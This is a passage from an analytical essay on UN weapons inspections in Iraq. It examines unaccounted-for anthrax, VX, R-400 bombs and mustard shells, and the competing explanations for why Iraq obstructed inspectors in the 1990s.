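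It also checked whether the missing yeast extract, one of the nutrients in the growth medium, would have been enough for 7,000 litres. That volume would have required about 140 kilograms, and Iraq had declared 167 kilograms lost or stolen.

The traces of anthrax were strong evidence that Iraq had concealed some production at Al Daura, but the agreement between the numbers was weaker evidence of how much. In a separate cluster on production, UNMOVIC described its estimates from fermenter capacity, including the 7,000 litres, as "maximum amounts". Iraq could have reached this maximum only by running the fermenters at both plants at full capacity until just before the war, and the equipment was equally consistent with any smaller amount.

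The yeast extract figures showed only that Iraq could have had enough material for 7,000 litres of anthrax. The 140 kilograms in question was about a third of one per cent of the roughly 43 tonnes of growth medium Iraq had imported. Inspectors had supervised the destruction of ten times that amount, some 1,400 kilograms, without anyone identifying the type of medium. UNMOVIC acknowledged that 140 kilograms fell within the margin of uncertainty, and decided that pressing Iraq further about yeast extract was unwarranted because the figures were unlikely to become more precise. But in its anthrax cluster it still asked Iraq to explain its unaccounted-for growth medium with credible evidence.

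### How 7,000 litres became 10,000

UNMOVIC did not spell out the sum behind its estimate of about 10,000 litres, but the parts are in its document:

3,400 litres left over after filling weapons, by Iraq's account + 7,000 undeclared litres = 10,400 litres

UNMOVIC also reached roughly the same number in a second way. It estimated, again from information it did not publish, that Iraq had stored about 21,000 litres of biological agent in bulk away from Al Hakam during the war, and that about half was anthrax. Iraq's own figures imply that it had about 12,500 litres of bulk agent of all types left after filling its weapons. Adding the undeclared 7,000 litres gives about 19,500, which is fairly close to 21,000.

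The total of 21,000 litres was UNMOVIC's own estimate of how much agent Iraq had stored, but it was easy to misread. The Irish Times' *Blix disputes Iraq's anthrax claims*, based on a draft of the document that Reuters had obtained, began by saying that the UN disputed Iraq's claim to have destroyed that amount, though Iraq had made no such claim.

UNMOVIC next had to decide whether Iraq had destroyed the 10,000 litres. It doubted that the bulk anthrax had stayed at Al Hakam during the war. Iraq had ordered its biological sites to evacuate dangerous materials and essential assets by 15 January 1991, and had moved out fermenters and growth medium. Leaving the anthrax behind would have been odd, since it was the most valuable thing there and bombing might have spread it as far as Baghdad.

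If the anthrax was elsewhere when the war ended, Iraq would have had to bring it back to Al Hakam to destroy it there in July. UNMOVIC thought this improbable. UN chemical weapons inspectors had started work in Iraq in early June, and Al Hakam's staff were busy removing signs of the weapons programme. They had to expect a biological team at any time, and a delivery of anthrax could have exposed the programme. UNMOVIC concluded that the declared destruction had very probably not happened. It reported a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist.

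UNMOVIC had good reasons to believe that Iraq had not taken the anthrax back to Al Hakam, but Iraq could have destroyed it somewhere else. UNMOVIC acknowledged that Iraq might have destroyed it later than declared, and asked for proof if so, but gave this possibility no weight in its estimate. It also counted all 3,400 declared litres as missing, although laboratories had found live anthrax at the declared disposal ground. A small amount could have left those traces, but if Iraq had destroyed a substantial part of its stock there, the missing total was below 10,000 litres.

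In February 2003, Iraq suggested that experts use advanced technology to examine the disposal ground at Al Hakam. UNMOVIC was not sure this would resolve the issue. If much of the anthrax had been dumped elsewhere, even a perfect survey of the site would have found too little and made Iraq look worse.

### Taha's account

Rihab Rashid Taha, a British-educated microbiologist, had run Al Hakam and for years had helped present Iraq's false account to inspectors. While in American custody, she told the Iraq Survey Group about a place that Iraq had never declared.

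According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare*, she said that in April 1991 Al Hakam personnel had taken some of the plant's anthrax and botulinum toxin to a bungalow at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad, and kept it there until May. They were supposed to return it to Al Hakam for disposal, but her staff later deactivated it and disposed of it at Radwaniyah instead. The group did not give an exact date. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Rod Barton, an Australian microbiologist who had worked for UNSCOM, UNMOVIC and the Iraq Survey Group, placed the disposal in July 1991, when the order to destroy all biological agents was given.

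The staff had dumped the bulk agent in a dangerous place. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, an annex on Iraq's stores of biological warfare agents, describes the area as surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks and within sight of the Radwaniyah presidential palace. Programme members said they kept silent mainly because they were afraid to tell the regime. When Iraq admitted its biological weapons programme in 1995, those involved decided not to disclose where they had moved and dumped the agent, and they kept this secret until several months after the 2003 invasion.

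The second reason they gave was that changing their account would only complicate matters with the UN and would not affect the material balance. The first part is plausible, since Iraq's earlier corrections had damaged its reputation. The second part would be true only if the anthrax dumped at Radwaniyah was part of the 8,445 litres Iraq had already declared. In that case, Iraq had lied about where it destroyed the anthrax but not about the amount. If the anthrax came from undeclared production, admitting it would have changed the balance considerably. The Iraq Survey Group gave no volume for the anthrax dumped there, so Taha's account alone cannot show what happened to UNMOVIC's 7,000 litres.

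It is also unclear how much Iraq's leaders knew. The evidence suggested that Ahmad Murtada, who headed the centre in charge of the biological programme, knew about the undeclared movement and destruction, but he denied it. Investigators could not determine whether the senior officials who dealt with the UN knew, so some of those who assured inspectors that Iraq's declaration was complete may have believed it was.

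### How far the evidence supported her

Several Iraqis described undeclared disposals of anthrax, at different places and with varying support. The Iraq Survey Group's chapter and annex contain these accounts:

| Place | What Iraqis told investigators | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Al Hakam, above ground | Staff deactivated an unknown number of tanks of anthrax in summer 1991 and dumped the contents there | UNSCOM found live anthrax at the declared disposal ground |
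| Radwaniyah | Taha's staff dumped deactivated anthrax in 1991 | No physical evidence reported |
| Desert near An Nibai | One of Taha's assistants dumped an unknown number of tanks in July 1991 | The assistant reportedly told UN inspectors this in early 1997 |
| Al Aziziyah firing range | Staff destroyed three tanks, about 3,000 litres in all | An officer's log listed two; searchers found remains of two and, by one account, parts of a third |
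| Al Hakam, underground | A 2,200-litre tank of anthrax and two smaller tanks stayed there during the war | Fate unknown |

If the report about An Nibai is right, inspectors had heard of an undeclared dumping site six years before the war. A former official in the programme said that the assistant had mentioned the site by accident. UNMOVIC did not discuss the site in the anthrax cluster of March 2003.

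The Iraq Survey Group also found support for the inspectors' view that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared. A former member of the programme said that it had, using about 550 kilograms of the nutrient peptone that Iraq had declared lost. UNMOVIC had based its argument on a different nutrient, yeast extract. Another Iraqi said that Al Hakam had kept producing agent until the day before the war, and that workers had also made anthrax at the vaccine plant. A manager there remembered smelling peptone two or three times a week during the year when the military industries had taken over part of the building. The group judged that Iraq had probably failed to declare thousands of litres, but it learned nothing more from its repeated attempts to confirm this with senior figures.

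The inspectors could not draw up a material balance for any of Iraq's biological agents, because they did not know with confidence how much of each agent Iraq had made at each plant, how much had gone into weapons, how many weapons Iraq had filled, or how much bulk agent it had destroyed. They also could not trace 22 of the 47 mobile tanks and small fermenters that Iraq had owned by 1990. The missing vessels had a combined capacity of about 21,000 litres, but the inspectors could not tell from a tank's absence whether it had been full or had been sold empty for scrap.

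The conditions in which Iraqi scientists spoke are another reason to treat their statements with care. Barton described these conditions to a parliamentary committee, as recorded in the Australian Senate's *Duties of Australian personnel in Iraq* (2005). At Camp Cropper, the American prison where he questioned one detainee, guards brought prisoners to interviews without asking whether they wanted to attend, and uncooperative prisoners could lose reading material or the use of a phone to call their children. He had also seen photographs that he believed showed some prisoners had been beaten soon after their arrest. Such pressure can produce false statements, but here it probably encouraged prisoners to say that weapons were hidden. Barton told Bowden (2006) that the Americans in the Iraq Survey Group had been certain the weapons existed and did not want to hear otherwise. Taha had her own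 motive for saying the anthrax was gone, since she had made it, but she also admitted to a deception that nobody had accused her of.

UNMOVIC (2004) called the findings on the production and disposal of anthrax "perhaps the most significant new information" about Iraq's past biological programme. It noted that most witnesses placed the destruction in 1991, though they disagreed about the details. It added that samples from Radwaniyah could do much to clarify the account, but it still considered Iraq's total production unresolved. *The Washington Times* went further, reporting that the mystery appeared to have been solved.

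The Iraq Survey Group saw "only a very small chance" that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003, a judgment that rested mainly on testimony. It had no evidence proving that Iraq had either kept the anthrax or destroyed all of it. Without samples from the ground or a record of the amounts, investigators could not account for all the anthrax after the war, although hardly anyone still expected to find it.

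### The lie and what it hid

"We knew there was a lie," Barton said in an interview quoted by Fox News (2005), "but we jumped to the wrong conclusions." Iraq had very probably made more anthrax than it declared, at a plant and in a month that it had denied using for production, and its scientists had lied about where the bulk stock went. UNMOVIC was right that some of it had never gone back to Al Hakam. But the people who had moved it were hiding an embarrassing disposal, and as far as anyone has been able to establish, no usable stock remained.

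The evidence available in March 2003 could not show whether Iraq had hidden the anthrax or dumped it. Either way, undeclared production would have left traces in the fermenters at Al Daura, and the scientists would have been evasive. All the main items in UNMOVIC's argument concerned events in 1990 and 1991: the annual report, the spray tanks, the evacuation order, the traces of anthrax and the cleaning of Al Hakam. They could show that Iraq had an undeclared stock when the Gulf War began. But a stock that survived for another twelve years would have needed storage, guards and people who knew about it, and UNMOVIC cited no sign of these for anthrax.

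Its "strong presumption" rested more on Iraq's burden of proof than on evidence that the anthrax had survived. Barton told Bowden that UN inspectors had privately expected to find at most a small quantity of old weapons of uncertain reliability. That expectation is hard to reconcile with a belief that Iraq had 10,000 litres of usable anthrax, but it makes sense if the figure was the amount Iraq had failed to prove it had destroyed.

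Colin Powell had already gone further in his speech to the Security Council on 5 February. He warned of "tens of thousands of teaspoons" of anthrax and, according to Fox News, said of the discrepancy in Iraq's accounts: "This is evidence, not conjecture. This is true." The discrepancy was real, and he could fairly call it evidence that Iraq's declaration was false, but whether any anthrax remained in Iraq was still conjecture.

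To correct the record when inspectors returned in late 2002, Taha would have had to tell a government she feared that her staff had dumped anthrax beside a palace. She would also have had to persuade inspectors who had caught her lying before. Investigators later found no documents to support what she and her colleagues said about the destruction. Samples from Radwaniyah might have helped her, but the inspectors could take them only if they knew where to dig.

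## VX, bombs and mustard shells that could not be counted

Iraq showed the inspectors the spot at Muthanna, its main chemical weapons plant, where it said staff had poured away the nerve agent VX. Chemists found remains of VX in the soil, which confirmed part of Iraq's account, but the inspectors still could not tell how much VX Iraq had made. They had similar trouble with bombs and artillery shells, although solid objects should be easier to count.

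### How much VX Iraq made

VX is one of the most toxic chemical weapons, and a person can absorb a fatal dose through the skin. Iraq left it out of its first declarations in 1991 and then admitted only to research. The amount it admitted making later rose from 260 kilograms in March 1995 to 1,250 kilograms that May and 3.9 tonnes in 1996, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 19 February 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998). Iraq's final account was that it had made 2.4 tonnes by the end of May 1988 and another 1.5 tonnes in 1990. Iraq said all of it had degraded quickly, and that staff had destroyed the earlier VX in 1988 and the rest in the summer of 1991.

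UNMOVIC found documents that supported the figure for 1988. Iraq offered almost no evidence for 1990. It said it had destroyed the records, and supported this with handwritten notes of spoken orders to get rid of any evidence of VX. It also offered stock lists from December 1990 and January 1991, which did not mention VX, as proof that none remained. But by Iraq's own account, the 1.5 tonnes still existed then, so lists that omitted them could not show that Iraq had no more.

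Fifteen experts from nine countries discussed VX with Iraqi officials in Baghdad in February 1998. They concluded that Iraq had been "capable of producing significant quantities" of VX before 1991, perhaps 50 to 100 tonnes, though of uncertain quality. Muthanna had made related chemicals on an industrial scale since late 1984, using more difficult processes. Iraq said it had assigned six or seven research teams to VX, yet VX was the only agent it claimed to have failed to scale up. The experts saw no credible technical reason for such a failure. The meeting did little to change their minds, because the head of the Iraqi delegation repeatedly answered technical questions himself instead of letting his specialists speak.

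Like the ceilings for anthrax, 50 to 100 tonnes was an estimate of what Iraq could have made. The experts also told the Iraqis that Iraq had "probably" produced VX in quantity, but Iraq could have stopped production for reasons that were not technical. The war with Iran ended in August 1988, and UNMOVIC later thought that Iraq had made no VX on an industrial scale in the second half of that year or in 1989, when it had no apparent military need for it. The need returned in 1990, and that December Kamal wrote on a report from Muthanna that the plant should concentrate on "producing VX as a final product". Iraq had almost no records of what the plant did in response.

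### What the soil could show

UNSCOM took its first samples at the dump site in April 1997. An American laboratory found chemicals that VX leaves as it breaks down, and Iraq accepted the results as proof that it had dumped the agent there, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998). The laboratory also found a stabiliser, which makes VX last longer in storage. Iraq had declared using only a few grams of it in research. The stabiliser had spread so widely and deeply that UNMOVIC judged Iraq had used far more.

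Soil sampling could not establish how much VX Iraq had dumped. A chemist can measure the concentration in a few samples, but to calculate the total, the inspectors would also have needed to know how much soil was contaminated, how evenly, and how much of the chemical had survived years of weather. Suppose the ground held traces equivalent to ten kilograms of VX. Iraq would have dumped 100 kilograms if a tenth of the original remained, but a tonne if only a hundredth did.

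In February 2003 Iraq proposed a way to measure the discarded VX. UNMOVIC doubted that the result would be accurate enough, and it wanted to know whether the VX made in 1990 had been pure and stable enough to store, not how much was in the ground. Even an exact measurement of 1.5 tonnes at the dump would not have ruled out the possibility that Iraq had kept another batch elsewhere.

### Conflicting tests on missile warheads

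Iraq insisted that it had never turned VX into a weapon and had filled three bombs and a rocket with it only to test how well it kept. To check this, UNSCOM sampled the remains of the 45 missile warheads that Iraq had secretly destroyed in 1991. Iraq said that 20 of them had held only alcohols, one part of a two-part nerve agent.

In June 1998 the American laboratory reported breakdown products of VX on some of the fragments. *The Washington Post* obtained its report from an Iraqi exile group and published the finding first, according to a news story archived by the Global Policy Forum. On 24 June Butler told the Security Council that the tests had uncovered evidence of VX and stabiliser in the warheads, a British minister informed Parliament (Hansard (1998)). Iraq rejected the results, and UNSCOM ordered more tests from the same laboratory and from laboratories in France and Switzerland.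 The results did not agree:

| Tests in 1998 | Fragments sampled | Traces of nerve agent | Traces of decontaminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, first round | 46 | VX breakdown products in some samples | None |
| American, second round | 43 | None | In five samples |
| French | 40 others, shared with the Swiss | One sample, from VX or another nerve agent, or possibly a detergent | Yes |
| Swiss | The same 40 | None | Yes |

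Twenty-one experts from seven countries reviewed these results that October and unanimously called all of them "conclusive and valid". The results conflict less than they seem to, because the later rounds mostly covered different fragments, and one clean fragment does not prove that the next is clean. But the experts could not explain why many of the later samples contained compounds that were absent from the first set. The American laboratory had rechecked its work to rule out contamination. The experts recommended asking Iraq where the fragments had come from and what had happened to them.

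The experts agreed that the VX residue contradicted Iraq's declarations. They also thought the decontaminant, which all three laboratories had found, did not fit Iraq's claim that the warheads had held only alcohols. The French experts pointed out that Iraq might have used the decontaminant to destroy biological agents, but others replied that Iraq had declared using different chemicals for that.

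The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Concludes Iraq Lied About Nerve Gas Arsenal* reported the outcome as a finding against Iraq, but noted that only the American laboratory had definitive evidence of VX. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Russian officials hinted that UNSCOM staff might have fabricated the evidence with VX samples from their own laboratory in Baghdad. More analysis of the same fragments could hardly have settled that accusation, because the dispute was now about how the residue had got there.

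The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had used VX as a weapon, though not in missiles. Iraq had dropped the three bombs on Iran in 1988 and later declared them as a storage test. Mahmud Bilal, the Iraqi scientist who supervised the secret destruction of chemical munitions, said the 20 warheads had contained the ingredients of sarin and a similar nerve agent. If he was right, this might account for the ambiguous French sample but not for the VX in the American samples, which the group still called unexplained.

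Iraq's declared VX quantities held up fairly well. The Iraq Survey Group's *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program* puts production in 1988 at 2.5 tons, close to the declared 2.4 tonnes. The group also accepted that Iraq had disposed of 1.5 tons of spoiled VX at the Muthanna dump, but it considered its heavy reliance on Bilal for its account of the destruction a weakness.

### Digging up the R-400 bombs

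The R-400 was a bomb for low-flying aircraft, with a parachute to slow its fall. Iraq developed it in 1990 for chemical agents and then adapted it for biological ones. In 1992 Iraq declared that it had made 1,200 R-400s, and after admitting its biological weapons programme in 1995 it raised the figure to 1,550. Iraq said it had destroyed the inventory that recorded each bomb's serial number and contents. It also said it had melted down surplus and rejected bombs, but the one document it offered as evidence did not specifically mention R-400s. UNSCOM could not account for at least 300 to 350 of the bombs.

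Iraq declared that it had destroyed all 157 of its filled biological bombs at the Al Aziziyah firing range. UNSCOM excavated the site in 1997 and uncovered about 23 bombs, whole or in fragments, but stopped because of the risk from unexploded munitions. Iraq resumed digging in February 2003. By 3 March its workers had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments.

The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives a final count of 104 bombs for 2003. With the 24 from the earlier dig, this accounted for 128 of the 157. The Australian Parliament's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* lists the other 29 as unaccounted for. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that liquid from two of the newly excavated bombs contained anthrax DNA.

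This was good evidence that Iraq had destroyed many biological bombs where it said it had. But even 157 base plates would not have proved that Iraq had destroyed 157 biological bombs, because the plates from biological bombs were indistinguishable from those of chemical R-400s. They may also have been identical to those of the imported conventional bomb on which Iraq had modelled the R-400. Iraq had coated the inside of the biological bombs with epoxy and painted a black stripe on the outside, and some fragments had these features. But it said it had left both off 25 bombs because the coating took too long.

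A perfect match would also have confirmed only the number Iraq had declared. Iraq said it had ordered 200 bodies for biological bombs, but UNMOVIC suspected it might have placed other orders. Photographs showed biological R-400s at Al Walid airbase in October 1991, although Iraq said it had never sent any there and had destroyed them all by August. UNMOVIC did not expect the excavation to resolve the issue, and it could not rule out that some filled bombs remained.

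The Iraq Survey Group took the eight complete bombs as a sign of how careless the destruction of 1991 had been. In its annex on chemical finds, it suggested that looters might have taken a few surviving munitions from the explosion pits. It also found an error in the part of the account that had seemed to balance. The UN had treated about 1,024 chemical R-400s distributed among Iraq's airbases as accounted for. Several sources told the group that Iraq had used a small percentage of these against the Shia uprising of March 1991, so the false account that the inspectors had accepted concealed an attack rather than surviving bombs.

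### The 550 mustard shells

Mustard is an oily liquid that blisters the skin and can kill if inhaled. Iraq declared that it had filled about 70,000 artillery shells with it and fired more than 54,000 of them by 1988. In 1996 discrepancies in its accounts showed that about 550 filled shells were missing, less than one per cent of the total. Together they would have held only a couple of tonnes of mustard.

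Iraq first claimed to have lost the 550 shells, then reported after an investigation that a fire near Karbala had destroyed them by accident. In March 2003 an Iraqi commission suggested that there might be no missing shells, because Iraq had based its accounting on approximations. This was possible, since a rounding error of one per cent in the number of shells filled could explain the gap. But because Iraq could not say whether the shells had burned or had never existed, both explanations were hard to believe. UNMOVIC had yet to review the new accounting when the war began.

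Some of the evidence pointed to ordinary disorder. In 1997, inspectors found 14 missing mustard munitions abandoned at an ammunition depot (UNMOVIC, 2004). Iraq had bought the empty shells as smoke munitions and generally painted over the original markings before filling them, according to another UNMOVIC (2004) document. An Iraqi source told the Iraq Survey Group that chemical weapons the army sent forward before a conflict often got mixed up with ordinary ammunition and were never accounted for again.

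After the invasion, most of the officials the Iraq Survey Group questioned repeated the story of the fire. But Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who had run Iraq's military industries, said the Special Republican Guard still had all 550 shells at Suwayrah in early 2003, and that a senior committee had decided to declare them just before the war. Amir Rashid, another senior official, confirmed that the committee had discussed the shells, but remembered the discussion being about burned ones. A third official remembered no discussion of Suwayrah.

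The group could not confirm Huwaysh's claim or find the shells, even with access to Iraq's former officials and depots. It remained concerned about hundreds of artillery rounds. Troops and investigators later recovered some old chemical munitions.

### A document that made the gap larger

In July 1998, UNSCOM inspectors found an Iraqi air force record on chemical bombs from the war with Iran. Iraq refused to hand it over and gave UNMOVIC a copy more than four years later. The record showed that the air force had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, whereas Iraq had declared 19,500, an exact difference of 6,526.

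If Iraq had filled as many bombs as it declared but used 6,526 fewer, it should have had 6,526 more left. UNMOVIC calculated that these would have contained about 1,000 tonnes of agent, mostly mustard. Blix gave this figure to the Security Council in February 2003. Before the document arrived, the mustard unaccounted for had been up to 550 shells and 450 bombs, or about 80 tonnes.

The number of missing bombs depended on how many Iraq had filled, which was also uncertain. According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM could not verify what Iraq acquired and used before 1988. If Iraq had exaggerated its wartime use, it might also have exaggerated the number of bombs it filled, and then fewer than 6,526 would be missing.

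Iraq replied that the document was incomplete because the Iraqi officer who compiled it in 1995 had no data from three airbases, where occupiers had destroyed the records in 1991. This would explain the whole difference only if the three bases had used a third of all the chemical bombs Iraq declared. Inspectors could have compared that share with other evidence of where the bombs had been sent. UNMOVIC asked for the officer's name and whereabouts, and was still reviewing the explanation in March 2003.

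In the meantime, Blix told the Council that without evidence to the contrary UNMOVIC "must assume these quantities are now unaccounted for" (quoted by the Iraq Inquiry). This followed from the burden of proof, but it put Iraq in an awkward position, because the inspectors had demanded documents for years and Iraq's account looked much worse when it finally produced an important one. The earlier figure of 80 tonnes had seemed more precise only because the inspectors knew less about bombs used in the war.

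The Iraq Survey Group saw the document as a sign of further Iraqi deception over chemical weapons. It did not find the 6,526 bombs, but concluded that Iraq had destroyed the vast majority of the chemical munitions left after the Gulf War. The open questions it described concerned hundreds of munitions.

### How long each agent lasts

Inspectors can disregard a missing stock of an agent that decays within months, even if they never learn what happened to it, because any that Iraq hid in 1991 would have been useless by 2003. But an agent that lasts for decades remains a possible weapon until someone finds it or shows that it is gone.

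Much of Iraq's nerve agent decayed quickly because it was impure. This hardly mattered during the war with Iran, since the army used the agent as fast as the factories could make it. Iraqi quality control records found by UNSCOM described rocket warheads in which the agent had degraded within months, and several that had leaked. UNMOVIC therefore thought it unlikely that any surviving nerve agent rockets would still work, although it could not fully account for them. However, Iraq could have filled empty warheads with fresh agent.

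Mustard could last much longer. UNMOVIC tested shells that had been in storage for at least twelve years and found that the mustard was still highly pure, so it took the 550 missing shells seriously even though they contained little agent. But Iraqi documents described many aerial bombs leaking as the mustard degraded and the pressure rose, so the 1,000 tonnes that the air force record had added might have been in poor condition even if the bombs existed. UNMOVIC still considered it possible that usable mustard bombs remained.

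VX shows how much this kind of reasoning depends on knowing what a country made. UNMOVIC estimated that the VX Iraq produced in bulk had to be used within about one to eight weeks. If all of Iraq's VX was like this, even the 50 to 100 tonnes of the 1998 estimate would have been no threat in 2003. But UNMOVIC believed that purer, stabilised VX could still have been usable, and the stabiliser in the soil at Muthanna suggested that Iraq had tried to make some of its VX last. To rule out the missing VX as a threat, the inspectors needed the 1990 production records, which Iraq said it had destroyed.

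According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the US government cited 1.5 tons of VX, 1,000 tons of mustard and 550 shells filled with mustard when it argued that Iraq had failed to account for its chemical weapons. The VX had probably spoiled years earlier, and the 1,000-ton figure came from a record that may have omitted three airbases. The 550 shells held a smaller amount of mustard, but any that survived could still have injured people in 2003.

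## Why Iraq kept acting as if it had weapons

By 1996 Iraq had almost no banned weapons left and sanctions had ruined its economy, so it seemed to have strong reasons to let the inspectors finish. Instead it turned them away from buildings, barred the Americans among them, and in 1998 stopped cooperating altogether. Many governments concluded that it must be hiding weapons. Scholars who have since studied recordings and papers from Saddam Hussein's government offer other explanations for Iraq's behavior.

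### Inspecting Saddam's guards

After Hussein Kamal defected in 1995, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had hidden so much for so long. It suspected the Special Security Organization, which was responsible for Saddam's safety, and the Special Republican Guard, which protected him and his palaces. The Iraq Survey Group later found that both had been involved. In the early 1990s the Special Republican Guard had concealed missiles, uranium enrichment equipment and technical documents, following instructions from Kamal and Saddam's son Qusay that the Special Security Organization passed on.

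To learn whether these services were still hiding anything, inspectors needed to enter their offices and barracks and read their papers. Later they asked to enter the palaces too. UNMOVIC wrote in its history of the inspections that the inspectors' right to go anywhere at any time had seemed beyond challenge, but that a reference to respecting Iraq's sovereignty suggested some limits. Iraq protested when inspectors came to military and security sites, and it refused them entry to some presidential sites.

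The Security Council demanded access in June 1996, and Rolf Ekéus, then head of UNSCOM, agreed to special rules for sites that Iraq called sensitive. The disputes continued, and the Council passed two more resolutions about them in 1997. That October, Iraq barred American inspectors from UNSCOM's teams. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated an agreement that let inspectors enter the presidential sites accompanied by diplomats.

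The agreement held for less than six months. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, a study of why threats fail, dates the final break to 5 August 1998, when Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating with the inspectors. The Council responded by suspending its regular reviews of sanctions, though it promised a "comprehensive review" if Iraq cooperated again. On 31 October Iraq suspended cooperation with monitoring as well. It reversed itself on 14 November under threat of American and British attack, but a month later Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus, reported that it was still obstructing his teams. He withdrew them on 16 December because the United States and the United Kingdom were about to bomb Iraq, although politicians often said afterwards that Saddam had thrown the inspectors out. The bombing lasted four days, and Iraq then refused to have the inspectors back.

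Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman and later head of the Iraq Survey Group, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Saddam blocked inspectors because he had learned early that the punishment would be light. If guards kept a team waiting for an hour or two while others cleared the building, the worst he could expect was more sanctions and very limited air strikes. The delay also spoiled the inspection, because a team that entered an empty office could not tell whether it had been empty all week or had held missile drawings that morning.

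### The spying dispute

Iraq accused UNSCOM of being a cover for espionage, and the accusation was partly true. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own and relied on governments for staff, equipment and information. Some of this help came from Israel, which Iraq regarded as an enemy. In January 1999, a few weeks after the bombing, American newspapers citing officials reported that the United States had collected intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM and had used a UN team to place spying devices there.

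UNSCOM needed intelligence from governments to find things Iraq had hidden, and its mandate did not forbid this. But the United States also wanted to remove Saddam, and information about his guards could help it do so. Iraqi spies had listened to the inspectors' supposedly secure phone calls and obtained their faxes, and they knew of the Israeli connection by early 1998.

UNSCOM's findings about anthrax and VX rested on laboratory samples, documents and Iraq's own admissions, so the revelations do not undermine them. But the revelations show that Iraq had a reason to keep inspectors away from the security services whether or not those services were hiding weapons. The December air strikes hit some of the same services, so Iraqi officials could easily believe that the inspectors had helped choose the targets.

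### A bluff aimed at Iran

The best-known explanation of Iraq's conduct, deterrence by doubt, is that Saddam gave up his weapons but wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to suspect that he still had some. He had fought Iran for eight years. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's report, he believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's ground offensives and that missile attacks on Tehran had broken its will to fight. If Iraq proved that it had neither, it would also reveal its weakness to Iran.

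Saddam supported this explanation. In June 2004 he told an American interrogator that fear of Iran was one of the main reasons he had misled the inspectors, according to a record published by the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that collects declassified documents. A Pentagon study of captured Iraqi papers described a policy of "purposeful ambiguity" aimed at Israel and possible plotters inside Iraq as well as Iran. Dupuis, in *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, quotes the study's conclusion that Saddam was trying to convince one audience that the weapons were gone and another that he still had them.

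But Saddam was a prisoner when he gave this account, and it made him look shrewder than the alternatives did. Ekéus, quoted in a Carnegie Endowment report, concluded from years of talks with Iraqi officials that rivalry with Iran had inspired all four of Iraq's banned programmes. This explains why Iraq built the weapons, but it does not show that Iraq kept inspectors out of a barracks in 1997 to make Iran think it still had them.

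The main difficulty is that Iraq kept denying that it had weapons, in private as well as in public. In a recording that Pauly dates to 1998, shortly before the break with the inspectors, Saddam worried that his colleagues might suspect him of hiding chemical weapons and missiles. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he told them.

In a lecture at the University of Oxford, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, described a further problem with the idea that Iraq used doubt about its weapons to hold off Iran. She had found it in Iraqi correspondence from early 2002, when officials were considering whether to publish the country's old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British claims that the programmes had resumed. They objected that publication would break Iraq's obligations under non-proliferation treaties, expose its former suppliers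 and reveal military details about its missiles. If the government had been relying on that doubt, somebody might have been expected to say that publication would end it, but officials raised security only in relation to missiles, and it was not a main theme.

Defenders of the theory can reply that Saddam kept such a bluff to himself, and the Pentagon study found that he left many close advisers unsure what Iraq had. That reply makes the theory hard to refute, since missing records would fit it as well as surviving ones. Duelfer observed in The Foreign Service Journal that Baghdad made its 1998 decisions about inspectors on the assumption that the United States already knew the weapons were gone. Saddam could still have hoped to fool Iran. He probably did see some advantage in its uncertainty, but there is little evidence from the time that he obstructed inspectors to create it.

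### Guarding Saddam's life

Gregory Koblentz, an American political scientist, argues that the obstruction of the late 1990s had more to do with Saddam's personal safety. UNSCOM wanted to inspect the same services that protected him. To learn how they hid a missile, inspectors would need to know which units moved it, who gave them orders and how they communicated. Much the same information would help anyone planning to kill or overthrow Saddam.

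The danger was real. In June 1996 Iraq broke up a CIA-supported coup plot, the same month UNSCOM was demanding access to Special Republican Guard sites. Koblentz's explanation also fits the disputes, which became most severe when inspectors turned from weapons factories to barracks, security offices and palaces.

This explanation works less well for Iraq's dealings with inspectors before 1996. An honest figure for VX production would not obviously have endangered Saddam's bodyguards, and protecting them did not require Iraq to plant conventional nosecones among the remains of its chemical warheads. The University of Oxford lecture offers a partial explanation. The security services had carried out much of the secret destruction of 1991, and Iraqi officials treated any mention of those services in a declaration as unacceptable. Because they left out many of the people who had destroyed the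 weapons, they could not explain the destruction convincingly. Iraq's biological programme also had close ties to the security services, and its scientists had tested agents on political prisoners.

Even where the explanation is right, it would not have helped an inspector outside a locked gate tell whether there were weapons inside. If Iraq had still been hiding warheads, it would probably have given them to the Special Republican Guard, which had hidden them before. The guard would have resisted a search whether or not it had warheads to hide.

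### The cost of another confession

Braut-Hegghammer sees Iraq's leaders as caught in a "cheater's dilemma". After they lied about their weapons, each new admission made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept sanctions in place.

The trouble began in spring 1991, when Kamal overruled Iraq's weapons scientists. They had recommended declaring everything at once, because inspectors were bound to find programmes with thousands of employees. Kamal decided that Iraq would admit only what he thought foreign governments already knew. When inspectors caught Iraq hiding nuclear equipment that June, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, offered Iraqi officials a way to save face by suggesting that they might have misread the resolution. The officials insisted that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, but gave up the claim within days.

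The choice became harder as the lies accumulated. In 1995, when UNSCOM had strong evidence of a biological programme, Tariq Aziz wanted to admit it. Kamal warned that sanctions would then never end. Iraq had hidden biological weapons in its figures for chemical ones, so correcting the biological account would force inspectors to reopen the chemical one. In a recording quoted by Pauly, Kamal urged Saddam not to disclose that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. As a compromise, Iraq admitted that July that it had made the agents but denied filling any weapons with them. Few people could have believed that Iraq had made thousands of litres of anthrax and left it all in tanks, but this version meant that it did not have to revise its munitions accounts.

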